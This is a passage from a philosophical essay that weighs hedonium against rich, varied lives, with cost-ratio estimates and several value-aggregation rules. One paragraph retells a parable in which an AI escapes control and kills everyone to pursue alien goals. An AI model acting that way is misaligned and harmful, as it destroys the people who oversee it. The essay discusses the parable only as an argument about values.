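Human moral systems seem to diverge in the same way. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that utilitarians and religious believers agree about giving to charity and not stealing from the poor. But if they took their principles to extremes, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer might have everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

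Several of Carlsmith's friends endorse repeated bliss or life in experience machines, though he admits that his social circle is unusual. If they would still endorse these things on reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard, putting them in charge would be about as bad as putting a paperclip-making AI in charge. People who want things mainly for themselves are even harder to reconcile with one another. If Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally, their similar psychology doesn't give them a shared goal.

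Carlsmith also suggests that utilitarians might split into camps that want "hedonium-1" and "hedonium-2", each with a slightly different idea of the best pleasure. Disagreement about what pleasure is could cause such a split. Someone who believes in hedonic tone and someone who follows Heathwood both call a hot bath pleasant, because in human brains the tone and the wanting usually occur together. But an engineer who maximized tone alone might build minds that don't want anything. A hedonist who follows Heathwood would conclude that those minds feel no pleasure and that a galaxy full of them is worthless. Hedonism may therefore be as fragile as the longer list of values it is meant to replace.

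Perhaps people would agree after enough reflection, and Yudkowsky would no longer differ with Carlsmith's friends about boredom. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky himself argues that reality corrects false beliefs but not goals, so reflection can lead to many different sets of values. He uses this to explain why an AI could end up with values we would hate, and Carlsmith asks why it doesn't apply to people too. Taken far enough, this reasoning would mean you couldn't trust even your future self, because reading a book or falling in love might change your values a little.

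Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips. The argument's weakest step is probably the move from losing a value completely to holding it slightly differently. Carlsmith cites Katja Grace's remark that Yudkowsky's examples involve quite specific changes.

Much of the danger also depends on the assumption that one person gets everything. If Mara controls a thousand galaxies, Tom may get nothing that he values. If they divide the galaxies equally, and the value each of them sees grows in proportion to the space, each gets half of what they could have had alone. Carlsmith points out that people have never shared exactly the same goals. Societies rely partly on checks and balances to stop anyone from holding absolute power over their neighbours. But dividing power helps only if some of those who share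 it have decent values. For example, Mara and Tom would gain very little from a galaxy divided between a machine that made staples and one that made thumbtacks.

### Judging a future we can't understand

Even people who agreed completely today might not know what they would approve of later. The LessWrong post *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures* describes watching videos of two distant futures. In one, AIs with no resemblance to humans replaced everybody long ago. In the other, humanity has spent a million years growing into beings the size of galaxies. Both videos would look like nonsense to us, so it isn't obvious why we should prefer the human future.

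The post answers that we can't see the worth of such a future at a glance. To judge it fairly, we might have to go through its major decisions in order, hear the arguments for each, and become clever enough to follow them. Some present projects, such as teaching and trying to understand things, might continue in forms we wouldn't recognize at first. People who kept asking what was worth doing would probably also discover good things we can't yet appreciate. We have no similar reason to expect good things from AIs that never shared our concerns.

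But the author concedes that after a million years of private study you would probably still find the galaxy-beings' world rather empty. Several copies of you who reflected separately would probably also find one another's conclusions silly, just as a child might become a mathematician or a composer and be glad either way to have avoided the other life. If so, there may be no single answer to what you would approve of on reflection.

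We could ask instead that each step in a civilization's development seem reasonable to the people who take it. The author doesn't think this guarantees a good result, and a fun theorist should agree, because reasonable steps could lead to hedonium. People might begin by curing depression, go on to remove boredom from dull jobs, and later decide that ambition causes more misery than it is worth. After enough such steps, they might become minds that do nothing except feel happy. This future would have developed continuously from human values, and a hedonist could regard it as moral progress. A fun theorist who objects has to claim either that somebody made a mistake along the way or that our present standards should limit how far later ones may change.

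### Aliens and artificial successors

Evolved aliens may be more likely than AIs to share some of our motives, because natural selection shaped them too. Yudkowsky allows that natural selection might have given them something like our boredom. But a partial resemblance to us could make a future worse. Sentient aliens who enjoyed cruelty might fill their galaxy with suffering, which a machine that made only paperclips would have no reason to do.

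Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic about AI. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they say they know of no reason to expect present training methods to produce minds that care about others or want happiness to exist. They put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50 percent, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still. Their best guess is that efficient thinking doesn't require consciousness, just as Deep Blue played chess well without it. They also think an AI is more likely to have pleasure and consciousness than a sense of humour, because the first two may be crude solutions to problems that many minds face.

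In a 2023 parable by Soares, an engineer who values complexity is reassured because an AI's goals will probably be complex. The AI then escapes, kills everyone, and fills galaxies with puppet shows. No two puppets speak the same lines, but nobody is there to watch and nothing feels enjoyment. The parable is a good reply to anyone who thinks complexity of content is enough for a valuable future. A hedonist would agree that it isn't enough, since the shows contain no pleasure.

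The case is much harder to judge if the puppets can feel and love to dance. The AI's goals would be just as strange, but they would have produced happy and varied lives. A fun theorist has reason to value that universe even though nobody in it inherited anything from us. It would probably still be worse than the best human future, since the puppets might never do anything but dance.

An optimist can argue that real AIs won't have goals picked at random. A system that learned from an enormous amount of human writing might be more like a child who grew up among humans than like a paperclip machine. We would then want to know whether such successors were conscious, cared about one another, got bored, kept learning, and wanted real achievements instead of a signal that they had succeeded. If each of these five qualities had an independent 90 percent chance, the chance of getting all five would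 be about 59 percent. It would be unwise to rely on this figure, because the qualities may tend to occur together and nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. Successors with four of the five might have lives almost as good as ours if the values of the qualities add, or nearly worthless lives if they multiply.

People can also believe that non-human successors would have excellent lives and still oppose letting them replace us. Yudkowsky and Soares want humans or their descendants to live alongside strange new minds one day. They think wiping out humanity would be a terrible wrong in itself, and they compare people who would kill everyone in the way of their own vision of the future to supervillains.

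### The hedonist's test

A hedonist values a future mind only by how much pleasure or pain it feels. The solitary octopuses, the dancing puppets and the aliens who replay one level of a video game all count. Their motives and ancestry matter only for the pleasure or pain they cause. So hedonists can answer the charge of parochialism more easily than fun theorists can.

But hedonists see no value in the lives of some minds that fun theorists might welcome. We can imagine conscious beings who make discoveries, keep promises and look after one another, but never feel pleasure or pain. However much they achieved, their civilization would add nothing to the hedonistic total. They would have all three qualities on Yudkowsky's short list, if boredom can be a preference for novelty with no unpleasant feeling. But he also hopes for enjoyable experiences, so it isn't clear how highly he would value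 them. Such beings might one day exist, since he and Soares doubt that the most efficient minds would use pleasure and pain. They might consider pleasure the parochial standard, because it's a device that evolution happened to use to make some animals repeat useful behaviour.

Hedonists also have to rely on human likeness as evidence of pleasure. We can tell that other people are enjoying themselves because their brains and behaviour resemble our own. We are somewhat less sure about dogs, and much less sure about insects. A mind built only for pleasure, with no memory, speech or face, would show few of the signs we use. Until we have a better way to tell what unfamiliar minds feel, a cautious hedonist might therefore prefer to create minds more like ours, even if they produced less pleasure from the same resources.

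## What simple pleasure and rich lives would cost

A cautious hedonist who creates human-like minds because their pleasure is easier to recognize may have to accept less pleasure in total. How much less depends on how many fewer resources simple bliss would need for the same amount of pleasure. People who argue for hedonium usually assume the difference is enormous, but nobody has measured it, and it could be small.

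### Where a brain's energy goes

A human brain needs about 400 kilocalories a day, or roughly 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. *The restless brain* reports that the brain uses 20 percent of an adult's energy, so a whole person uses around 100 watts, not counting the energy used for houses, farms and roads.

Much of the brain's work seems to have little to do with feeling good. It turns signals from the eyes into a sharp picture, keeps the body upright and stores names. *Neuroscience of Behavior* says that a substantial part of the brain's energy supports plans, predictions and goals that don't directly move any muscle. A mind with no body and nothing to plan could do without all this. Neuroscientists have found small "hedonic hotspots" in rats' brains, where certain drugs make sweet food seem more pleasant. So the machinery specific to pleasure may be small,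 although the hotspots work as part of a much larger brain.

Published estimates divide the brain's energy use by what cells do, and don't show how much goes to pleasure. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, cites an estimate that 28 percent maintains the resting voltage of neurons and 13 percent powers their firing. *Cognition is entangled with metabolism* puts cellular housekeeping at up to a third of neurons' energy use, while *The restless brain* gives 60 to 80 percent for signalling. According to *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, communication in the human cortex uses 35 times more energy than computation. A compact mind with short connections might therefore need much less energy, whether it only felt pleasure or also wrote symphonies.

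*The restless brain* also reports that a task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5 percent above its resting level. If a blissful mind needed all the resting activity and could leave out only the tasks, it would save less than 5 percent of the energy.

### The cost ratio

The cost ratio, $k$, is the pleasure hedonium yields per joule, divided by the pleasure rich lives yield per joule. A joule is the energy that one watt supplies in a second. If $h$ is a mind's average hedonic level and $w$ is its power in watts, then

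$$k=\frac{h_{\text{simple}}/w_{\text{simple}}}{h_{\text{rich}}/w_{\text{rich}}}=\frac{h_{\text{simple}}}{h_{\text{rich}}}\times\frac{w_{\text{rich}}}{w_{\text{simple}}}.$$

Suppose a person has an average pleasure level of 5 and a brain that uses 20 watts, while a simple mind has a level of 10 and uses 0.2 watts. The simple mind's pleasure is twice as intense and it needs a hundredth of the power, so $k$ is 2 × 100 = 200. If we count the person's whole body, at 100 watts, $k$ rises to 1,000.

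The larger figure is misleading if the simple mind runs on a computer of the distant future. A civilization with such computers could probably run rich lives on them too, without bodies or farms. We have to give both kinds of mind the same technology to find out what simplicity saves. We should also let engineers make the rich lives more pleasant. The people in David Pearce's future averaged 85 on a scale where steady bliss was 100. The simple mind's advantage in intensity over them is about 1.18 instead of 2, which lowers $k$ from 200 to about 118.

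Rich lives need more than brains. If people must climb real mountains, some matter has to be used for mountains, which feel nothing. A real friend's brain needs another 20 watts, but the friend enjoys the friendship too, so the pleasure per joule need not fall. A simulated friend without feelings might use less power but would add no pleasure of its own.

### Pleasure and pain per joule

In a 2012 blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Carl Shulman notes that life on Earth uses a tiny part of the Sun's output, and that animals' nervous systems use even less. Very efficient computers could run emulations, or software that reproduces how those nervous systems work, using far less energy than the animals need. Programmers could then strip the software down to whatever features produce the most pleasure.

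Only the stripping down makes $k$ larger. More sunlight and better computers would help a civilization of composers just as much.

Shulman mainly asks whether hedonium would produce pleasure as efficiently as its opposite, which he calls dolorium, would produce pain. He expects them to be equally efficient. If pleasure has to be connected with memory, decisions or conscious reflection, then pain presumably does too, so the machinery for each should require about the same resources.

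Shulman thinks evolution explains why pain may seem more powerful to us than pleasure. An animal that suffers a deadly injury loses all the offspring it might still have had, while a single sex act usually gains it much less. Evolution would therefore tend to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. An engineer would not be bound by this, and could build minds whose pleasures were far more intense than ours. If our best pleasures were at level 10 and our worst pains at −100, a mind kept at 100 would feel ten times as much pleasure as we do at our happiest. This greater intensity would raise $k$ only if a mind that also thought and worked could not feel the same pleasure.

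A commenter, Gwern, objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy. If pleasure requires an orderly, unlikely state and pain a disorderly one, pleasure will take more resources to create and maintain than pain. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to damage because that was useful to animals, and an artificial mind need not have that link. That seems right for a mind that runs as software, since a working computer is in an orderly state whichever program it runs. But neither of them knows what programs would produce pleasure and pain, so it is only a sensible starting assumption that both would take equal resources.

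Another commenter asked whether the minds would have any contact with the outside world. If a mind is pleased only when it knows the world is as it wants, pleasing it also takes the resources needed to make the world that way.

### What is a unit of pleasure?

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) thinks Shulman's question is too unclear to answer. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. We could call a unit of fear a "fearon" and a unit of pride a "pridon", but we still wouldn't know what to count. Units of pleasure, or hedons, have the same problem. He worries that pleasure and pain may not come in quantities that anyone could add and subtract, in which case a better measuring instrument wouldn't help.

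One proposal is to measure pleasure by counting just-noticeable differences, where one unit is the smallest step between two levels of pleasure that a person can detect. Knutsson replies that a machine could score very high on this measure without feeling anything we would recognize as great pleasure.

Imagine a one-watt machine that feels only mild contentment but can distinguish 1,000 levels of it. A person with a 20-watt brain can feel much stronger pleasure but distinguishes only 50 levels. The machine also has the equivalent of 4 billion neurons, and the person has 80 billion. Here is how $k$ changes with the unit:

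| Unit of pleasure | Machine | Person | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just noticeable differences | 1,000 | 50 | 400 |
| What someone who had felt both would trade | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Billions of neurons or their equivalent | 4 | 80 | 1 |

The machine and the person are the same in every row, so measuring their energy use more accurately would not help us decide which figure to believe.

We could choose the unit by asking what matters morally. Shulman acknowledges that measuring pleasure and pain involves normative premises, and that some people build a moral weighting into the unit. But then $k$ depends partly on value judgments. Someone who thought mild, endless contentment was worth little would give it few units and report a low $k$, while an enthusiast for hedonium would report a high one, so their disagreement about value would look like a disagreement about engineering.

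Shulman hopes to limit this problem by using evidence such as people's choices and the number of neurons involved. Knutsson replies that Shulman doesn't explain how such evidence supports his symmetry. To count the neurons behind equal amounts of pleasure and pain, for example, we must already know which amounts are equal.

A hedonist might answer with the theory Ole Martin Moen defends in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary, as hot and cold are on a temperature scale. "More pleasure" and "less pleasure" would then refer to positions on that dimension. But to calculate $k$, we also need to know that one step along it is the same size in a person as in a machine that has no memory or behaviour we could compare with the person's.

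I think Knutsson is right that a precise value of $k$ means little without an account of the unit. But we can sometimes compare pleasures without one. If two computers run exactly the same blissful mind and one uses half as much power as the other, it produces pleasure twice as efficiently on any reasonable unit. Comparison becomes difficult when the minds are very different, as they are with hedonium and rich lives.

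### Minds that benefit more than we do

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They argue that digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in many ways. For example, if the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

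Digital minds could also run faster than human ones. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years in one calendar year. That would greatly benefit the mind, but it wouldn't necessarily save energy. Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost to rise roughly in line with speed at first, and a mind that runs twice as fast on twice the power gets the same pleasure from each joule.

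Pleasure could be more plentiful. Hunger limits how much we enjoy food, and boredom and tolerance reduce most other pleasures. People who enjoy high status need somebody below them. Engineers could loosen these limits, and perhaps create levels of pleasure that no human brain can reach.

But rich lives could have most of these advantages too. Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds that pursue elaborate projects without losing motivation. They also suggest dividing friendship into parts, such as loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, and combining them more efficiently. A digital mind might then have more and deeper friendships than any human. They argue that digital minds could benefit far more from resources than biological humans do, but this doesn't show that simple digital minds would be much more efficient than complex ones.

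They come closest to showing this when they discuss the structure of the brain. Much of the cortex processes detailed images, yet blind people seem just as conscious as anyone else, which is a good reason to think a mind could feel pleasure without the parts that process vision. Removing those parts might save only a modest amount of energy, though. If vision used a quarter of the brain's energy and nothing else changed, leaving it out would give a $k$ of only 1.33.

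### The physical limit on computing

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit of information. The minimum is

$$E=k_B T\ln 2,$$

where $T$ is the temperature above absolute zero and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38\times10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin (it has nothing to do with the cost ratio). At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to roughly $3.0\times10^{-21}$ joules. A 20-watt device at that temperature could therefore erase at most about $7\times10^{21}$ bits per second. Sandberg gives a limit more than twice as high, because he uses a smaller energy per bit than the formula implies.

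Brains seem to use far more energy than this limit requires. Sandberg uses a simple model in which a neuron loses about one bit of information each time it fires. If 100 billion neurons each fire once a second, the brain loses $10^{11}$ bits per second, which would require only $3\times10^{-10}$ watts at the limit. The real brain uses almost 70 billion times as much. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound, since the brain may lose far more information than the model suggests.

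At 3 kelvin, a computer's minimum energy per bit erased would also be about a hundred times lower than at body temperature. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could use even less energy, although correcting errors would use some.

None of this tells us how many bits a mind must erase to feel a second of joy. A mind could presumably erase a vast number of bits and feel nothing, as a data centre deleting old emails probably does. The limit also applies equally to hedonium and to rich lives. If both run at the limit and at the same temperature, the energy per bit cancels out, and

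$$k=\frac{n_{\text{rich}}}{n_{\text{simple}}},$$

where $n$ is the number of bits that each kind of mind erases per unit of pleasure. If rich lives erase 20 billion bits per unit and hedonium erases 100 million, $k$ is 200. Physics gives neither number.

We don't know how much energy a rich digital life would need either. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites estimates from 2008 that emulating a human brain would take between $10^{15}$ and $10^{30}$ operations per second, depending on how much biological detail the emulation needs. A graphics chip that Sandberg mentioned in 2016 used about 0.04 billionths of a joule per operation. On such chips, an emulation would need 40 kilowatts at the lowest estimate, which is 2,000 times what a brain uses. At the highest estimate, it would need about two million times the power all of humanity uses.

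Sandberg himself thinks a machine may not need to copy neurons to produce pleasure. A computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs an hour. If different processes can produce pleasure, as different processes can sort a list, a good program might need very little computation to produce it. But if pleasure depends on the detailed activity of something like a brain, a program that skips that detail may not produce pleasure.

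### The least a mind needs

There is no accepted theory of which systems feel anything. Shulman and Bostrom point out that many theories precise enough to apply to computers seem to imply that extremely simple systems are conscious. Some people will take this as a sign that hedonium is feasible, and others as a reason to reject the theories.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *illusionists should try to build hedonium* is fairly optimistic about simple minds. Illusionists about consciousness accept that pain hurts, but deny that experience has any special property that science could never describe. On their view, pleasure is a physical process in the brain, so researchers could in principle identify the process and build it with few resources. The post suggests that some forms of hedonium could be very simple, but admits that nobody has drawn up a plan for making it. Researchers would also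 have to decide which features of pleasure matter morally, which raises Knutsson's question about the unit again. Laughing often accompanies pleasure, for instance, but an animal's pleasure doesn't matter less because the animal can't laugh.

Pleasure might require a fairly complex mind. If pleasure is an attitude, as some theories hold, a mind must at least be able to want its experience or be pleased about it. It may also need some sense that the experience is its own. Another argument is that a state counts as happiness only because of its connections with memories, expectations and the world. A program that repeats "I am happy" forever would work the same way if we replaced "happy" with "miserable", so the words alone can't make it happy.

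Finally, pleasure might arise only when many parts of a brain share information. If so, a small pleasure circuit might feel nothing by itself.

To see how such requirements affect $k$, we can return to the simple mind with a level of 10 and a power of 0.2 watts. All the figures are invented, and the rich mind uses 20 watts in every case:

| What turns out to be true | Level of simple mind | Its power (watts) | Level of rich mind | $k$ |
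|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small circuit is enough | 10 | 0.2 | 5 | 200 |
| Pleasure needs memory and a self | 10 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| It needs most of an integrated brain | 10 | 16 | 5 | 2.5 |
| The same, but engineers also make rich lives happier | 10 | 16 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Intensity is proportional to a mind's size | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 2 |
| The simple mind feels nothing | 0 | 0.2 | 5 | 0 |

The ratio could be even closer to 1. If a blissful mind needs all the activity of a resting brain, and engineers can make a busy mind just as happy, simplicity saves only the small amount of extra activity that tasks require. If tasks add 5 percent, $k$ is 1.05.

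There may also be a limit to how good pleasure can feel. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions Epicurean views on which the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. On such a view, hedonium couldn't feel better than a contented person. It could still be more efficient than a person if contentment needed little power.

The expected value of $k$ can be large even when consciousness is uncertain. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the 0.2-watt mind works as intended and a 90 percent chance that it feels nothing. Its expected pleasure per joule is 20 times that of the rich life, even though the mind will probably feel none. A hedonist who relies on this figure needs some reason to think the chance is 10 percent rather than one in a million.

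### Cheap minds and cheap pleasure

A small mind can use little power and still produce little pleasure per watt. According to *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, a mouse brain has about 75 million neurons and probably uses around 15 thousandths of a watt. The paper gives the human brain about 80 billion neurons and 15 watts, a little below the usual figure. The power for one human brain could therefore run about a thousand mouse brains. But if a mouse feels only a thousandth as much pleasure as a person, the thousand mice together feel no more than the person.

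Larger brains seem to use about as much energy per neuron as smaller ones. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans. Estimated glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 percent, so a brain's total energy use rises roughly in proportion to its number of neurons.

What matters, then, is how fast pleasure rises with size. Suppose that a mind with $N$ neurons can feel pleasure in proportion to $N^a$, while its cost is proportional to $N$. The pleasure per joule from minds a thousand times smaller than ours, divided by the pleasure per joule from minds like ours, is

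$$k=1000^{\,1-a}.$$

If $a$ is ½, the small minds are about 32 times as efficient. If $a$ is 1, size makes no difference. If $a$ is 1½, the small minds are about 1/32 as efficient, and it would be better to build a few giant minds. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the best. A giant mind built for pleasure could still be simple in other ways, but this calculation doesn't require it to be.

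*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom sometimes conflate one mind that benefits enormously with many minds that each need few resources and together benefit a great deal. The distinction matters for what we owe to a particular mind. But a million minds at pleasure level 1 produce as much pleasure per joule as one mind at level 1 million, as long as both use the same total power.

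In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts how much of digital minds' welfare, ten years after the first such mind exists, will come from minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5 percent and the most common was zero. Some participants doubted that "1,000 times" meant anything here. Others thought welfare might rise more slowly than computing power, which would make tiny minds more efficient than giant ones. We can learn little from the survey about hedonium made of tiny minds, because Caviola and Saad told participants to ignore any mind with much less capacity for welfare than a human. Participants were also predicting what people would actually build, and many saw no commercial reason to build minds with very large capacities for welfare.

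### The cost of designing it

The ratio covers only the resources used in operation. Knutsson points out that Shulman's comparison leaves out the resources needed to produce the optimized hardware and its software. Minds that can live rich lives have already evolved, while nobody knows how to design hedonium.

Suppose a civilization has 1,000 units of energy, and rich lives yield one unit of pleasure per unit of energy. If designing hedonium takes 100 units, 900 remain to run it. With $k = 2$, the hedonium yields 1,800 units of pleasure, compared with 1,000 from rich lives. With $k = 1.05$, it yields only 945, so rich lives would have produced more. In general, hedonium produces more pleasure than rich lives only if designing it takes less than $1-1/k$ of the available energy.

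The research would probably be worthwhile for a civilization with the energy of a thousand stars even if $k$ were only slightly above 1, because it would need to find the design only once and could then copy it. Checking that the design worked would be much harder. An error might leave the minds feeling nothing, or make them suffer. If Shulman is right that pleasure and pain are equally efficient, a design that accidentally maximized pain would produce as much pain per joule as the intended design would have produced pleasure.

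## What the totals say about each future

Suppose hedonium feels as good as its engineers intended. We can then compare the two futures with invented numbers. A civilization has 100 units of energy. One unit of energy supports one rich life, which has one unit of pleasure left after subtracting its pain. That unit of energy could instead run 1,000 hedonium minds with one unit of pleasure each, so the energy ratio $k$ is 1,000. The hedonistic total is 100 if the civilization uses all its energy for rich lives, and 100,000 if it uses it all for hedonium.

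To apply the other rules, suppose also that each rich life has a complexity score of 1 and differs from all the others, while the hedonium minds score 0 and are exactly alike. The last column assumes that hedonium yields no more pleasure per unit of energy than rich lives do.

| Rule | Rich lives | Hedonium, $k=1{,}000$ | Hedonium, $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic total | 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
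| Addition, with complexity weighted at 10 | 1,100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Multiplication | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Priority for complexity | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Square root of the number of copies | 100 | 316 | 10 |
| Natural logarithm of one plus the number of copies | 69.3 | 11.5 | 4.6 |

Under addition, the rich lives are worth $100+100w$, where $w$ is the weight of complexity. They beat hedonium only if $w$ is above $k-1$, which is 999 when $k$ is 1,000. So a person who believes that the friendship and discovery in a life matter ten times as much as its pleasure must still choose hedonium when $k$ is 1,000, and would choose the rich lives only if $k$ were below 11.

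Under multiplication, rich lives have the higher total at every $k$ if hedonium has no complexity. But if engineers could raise each hedonium mind's complexity score to 0.001 without using more energy, the two futures would tie at 100, and any higher score would put hedonium ahead.

The square-root result also depends on how much energy there is. With 100 units, hedonium is worth about 316 and the rich lives are worth 100. With 10,000 units, hedonium is worth about 3,162 and the rich lives are worth 10,000, provided the civilization can keep finding new lives to live. Under this rule, hedonium is worth more only when there are fewer than $k$ units of energy.

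Under the logarithmic rule, a single life is worth about 0.69, so 100 different lives are worth 69.3. Hedonium is worth much less, unless every small difference makes a new kind of mind. In that case, eight slightly different designs with 12,500 copies each would be worth about 75 in total, more than the 100 rich lives.

### When a hedonist would keep complexity

At $k=1$, both futures have the same hedonistic total, so a hedonist has no reason to prefer either. For $k$ between 1 and 1,000, whether a hedonist would keep a given part of a rich life depends on the part and on how much pleasure would be given up to keep it.

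Suppose that adding some feature to a mind raises its pleasure by a fraction $a$ and its energy use by a fraction $b$. Its pleasure per unit of energy is then multiplied by

$$\frac{1+a}{1+b}.$$

If memory adds 10 percent to a mind's pleasure and 5 percent to its energy use, pleasure per unit of energy rises by almost 5 percent, so a hedonist would keep memory. But a hedonist would leave out friendship if it adds 10 percent to pleasure and 20 percent to energy use, because pleasure per unit of energy then falls by about 8 percent, even though every mind is happier. Engineers would have to test some features together, since friendship would add little pleasure for a mind that can't remember its friends.

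A hedonist would therefore keep complexity only where pleasure depends on it or where it doesn't reduce the total. The first case includes any complex minds needed to maintain the hedonium. Spending one unit of energy on them would leave a total of 99,001, and a hedonist would still look for a way to maintain the hedonium with fewer of them.

Complexity that doesn't change the total pleasure is less secure. If a sense of humour added no pleasure and used no energy, a hedonist would be equally willing to include it at a fun theorist's request or remove it at someone else's.

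### Copies of the best life

Under multiplication, a civilization has a reason to keep complex lives but no reason to keep them different from one another. Suppose the 100 rich lives range in value from 0.8 to 1.2 and average 1. Replacing them all with copies of the best one would raise the total from 100 to 120.

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), William MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. He argues that nearly all prominent theories about the value of populations face it:

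1. Start with a world of very different, excellent lives.
2. Raise everyone's welfare to the level of the best-off person. That makes the world better, since it is better for everybody who wasn't already at that level.
3. The welfare levels are now the same as in a world of identical copies of the best-off person.
4. If only welfare levels count, those two worlds are equally good.
5. Therefore the world of copies is better than the varied world we started with.

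MacAskill rejects the fourth step. In his alternative, every experience lights up its own place in a landscape of possible kinds of experience, along with some nearby places. More experiences of the same kind make a place brighter, but each adds less than the one before, and the brightness has a limit. The value of a world is the total brightness of its good experiences across the landscape, minus the total brightness of its bad ones.

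His toy version has nine cells in a square, and a cell that receives an amount $x$ of welfare is worth $x/(x+1)$. A single kind of experience reaches at most six cells, so a world with only that kind is always worth less than 6, however large it grows, while a varied world can get arbitrarily close to 9. In the full theory, one kind of experience reaches only a tiny part of the landscape, so a world with only that kind would be worth far less than two thirds of the maximum.

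This view treats near-copies much as it treats exact copies, so eight designs of hedonium would add very little value over one. It also discounts the first copies only a little. In *The Saturation View*, a blog post replying to comments on the draft, MacAskill says that two bliss-clones are a lot better than one.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from the uniform world to the varied one makes somebody's life worse without making anyone's better. MacAskill replies that we accept something similar within a single life. If you choose a long life of many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, some of your future moments will be less good than they could have been, but your life as a whole will be richer. He suggests thinking of everyone as living one life. But nobody lives through all the lives in a universe, so nobody gets to enjoy their variety as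 you enjoy the variety in your own life. He grants that his view probably won't persuade people who don't mind the uniform world.

Discounting copies makes the value of what we do depend on what exists elsewhere, as in the case of the woman with the kidney stone. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) considers a background population, one that our choices can't affect. When this population is large enough, many theories that don't simply add up welfare come to agree with theories that do.

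This could happen under the square-root rule. Suppose galaxies we can never reach already contain a trillion copies of our hedonium mind and a trillion copies of each of our rich lives. Adding our 100,000 hedonium minds would raise the value of the universe by about 0.05, and adding our 100 rich lives would raise it by about 0.00005. The hedonium would add a thousand times as much value, as it does under the hedonistic total. If the distant galaxies contained the hedonium but none of the rich lives, our rich lives would add 100 and our hedonium would still add only 0.05.

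So someone using this rule to reject hedonium may first need to know what others in those galaxies have built. A reader of MacAskill's post added that if the universe is infinite and varied enough, our actions might add no value.

### How much each side would lose

When $k$ is 1,000, a hedonist thinks the future of rich lives achieves 0.1 percent of what was possible, while a fun theorist who multiplies thinks hedonium achieves nothing. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a similar pair of cases. If goods such as friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, a future full of "happiness machines" might lose almost everything of value. If only conscious experience matters, a future of rich lives might be a huge waste of resources that could have run happiness machines.

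The essay measures value by which gambles are worth taking. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50 percent chance of it, with extinction otherwise, is better than having the other for certain. So a hedonist who maximizes the expected total should give up a guaranteed future of rich lives for a 0.2 percent chance of hedonium and a 99.8 percent chance of extinction, because 0.2 percent of hedonium's total of 100,000 is 200. Few people who say hedonium would be better mean that they would take this gamble. A fun theorist who maximizes the expected total would refuse it, but would be indifferent between hedonium and extinction without suffering.

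Fun theorists can also lose most of what they want even if no one builds hedonium. Forethought uses a toy model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one in a thousand is worth at least 0.48. So a future could seem wonderful in most respects and still fall far short of the best.

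The model is only an illustration, since the factors might not be independent and nobody knows how many there are. It also doesn't describe hedonism. But Forethought argues that most of the possible value is also hard to achieve on views where value grows in proportion to resources, as the hedonistic total does. A civilization would have to use most of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, and use them for almost exactly the right thing. A perfect hedonium civilization that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best outcome.

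### Dividing the resources

Nobody would have to divide anything if hedonists and fun theorists came to agree. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that they probably would not. Different theories of welfare recommend similar things today largely because health and wealth are useful on all of them. Better technology would make their recommendations diverge, as it did with Mara's and Tom's goals. The essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres must still be close together, but we can't infer much from that about how far apart they will be after a hundred miles.

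Forethought describes one way people might converge without aiming at the overall good. If we can directly detect the goodness of an experience by having it, as Sinhababu and Rawlette think, everyone might come to seek the same excellent experiences for themselves. But the best experiences might be possible only for very alien minds, and people could not have them without ceasing to be who they are. People might also accept hedonism without wanting to turn themselves into machines for producing pleasure.

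Suppose hedonists and fun theorists both value energy in proportion to its amount, and they agree to share 100 units. If hedonists get 99 units and fun theorists get 1, the hedonistic total is 99,001, or about 99 percent of the hedonists' best possible outcome, while fun theorists get 1 percent of theirs. If the shares are reversed, hedonists get about 1.1 percent and fun theorists get 99 percent. Each side's percentage of its best outcome roughly matches its share of the energy.

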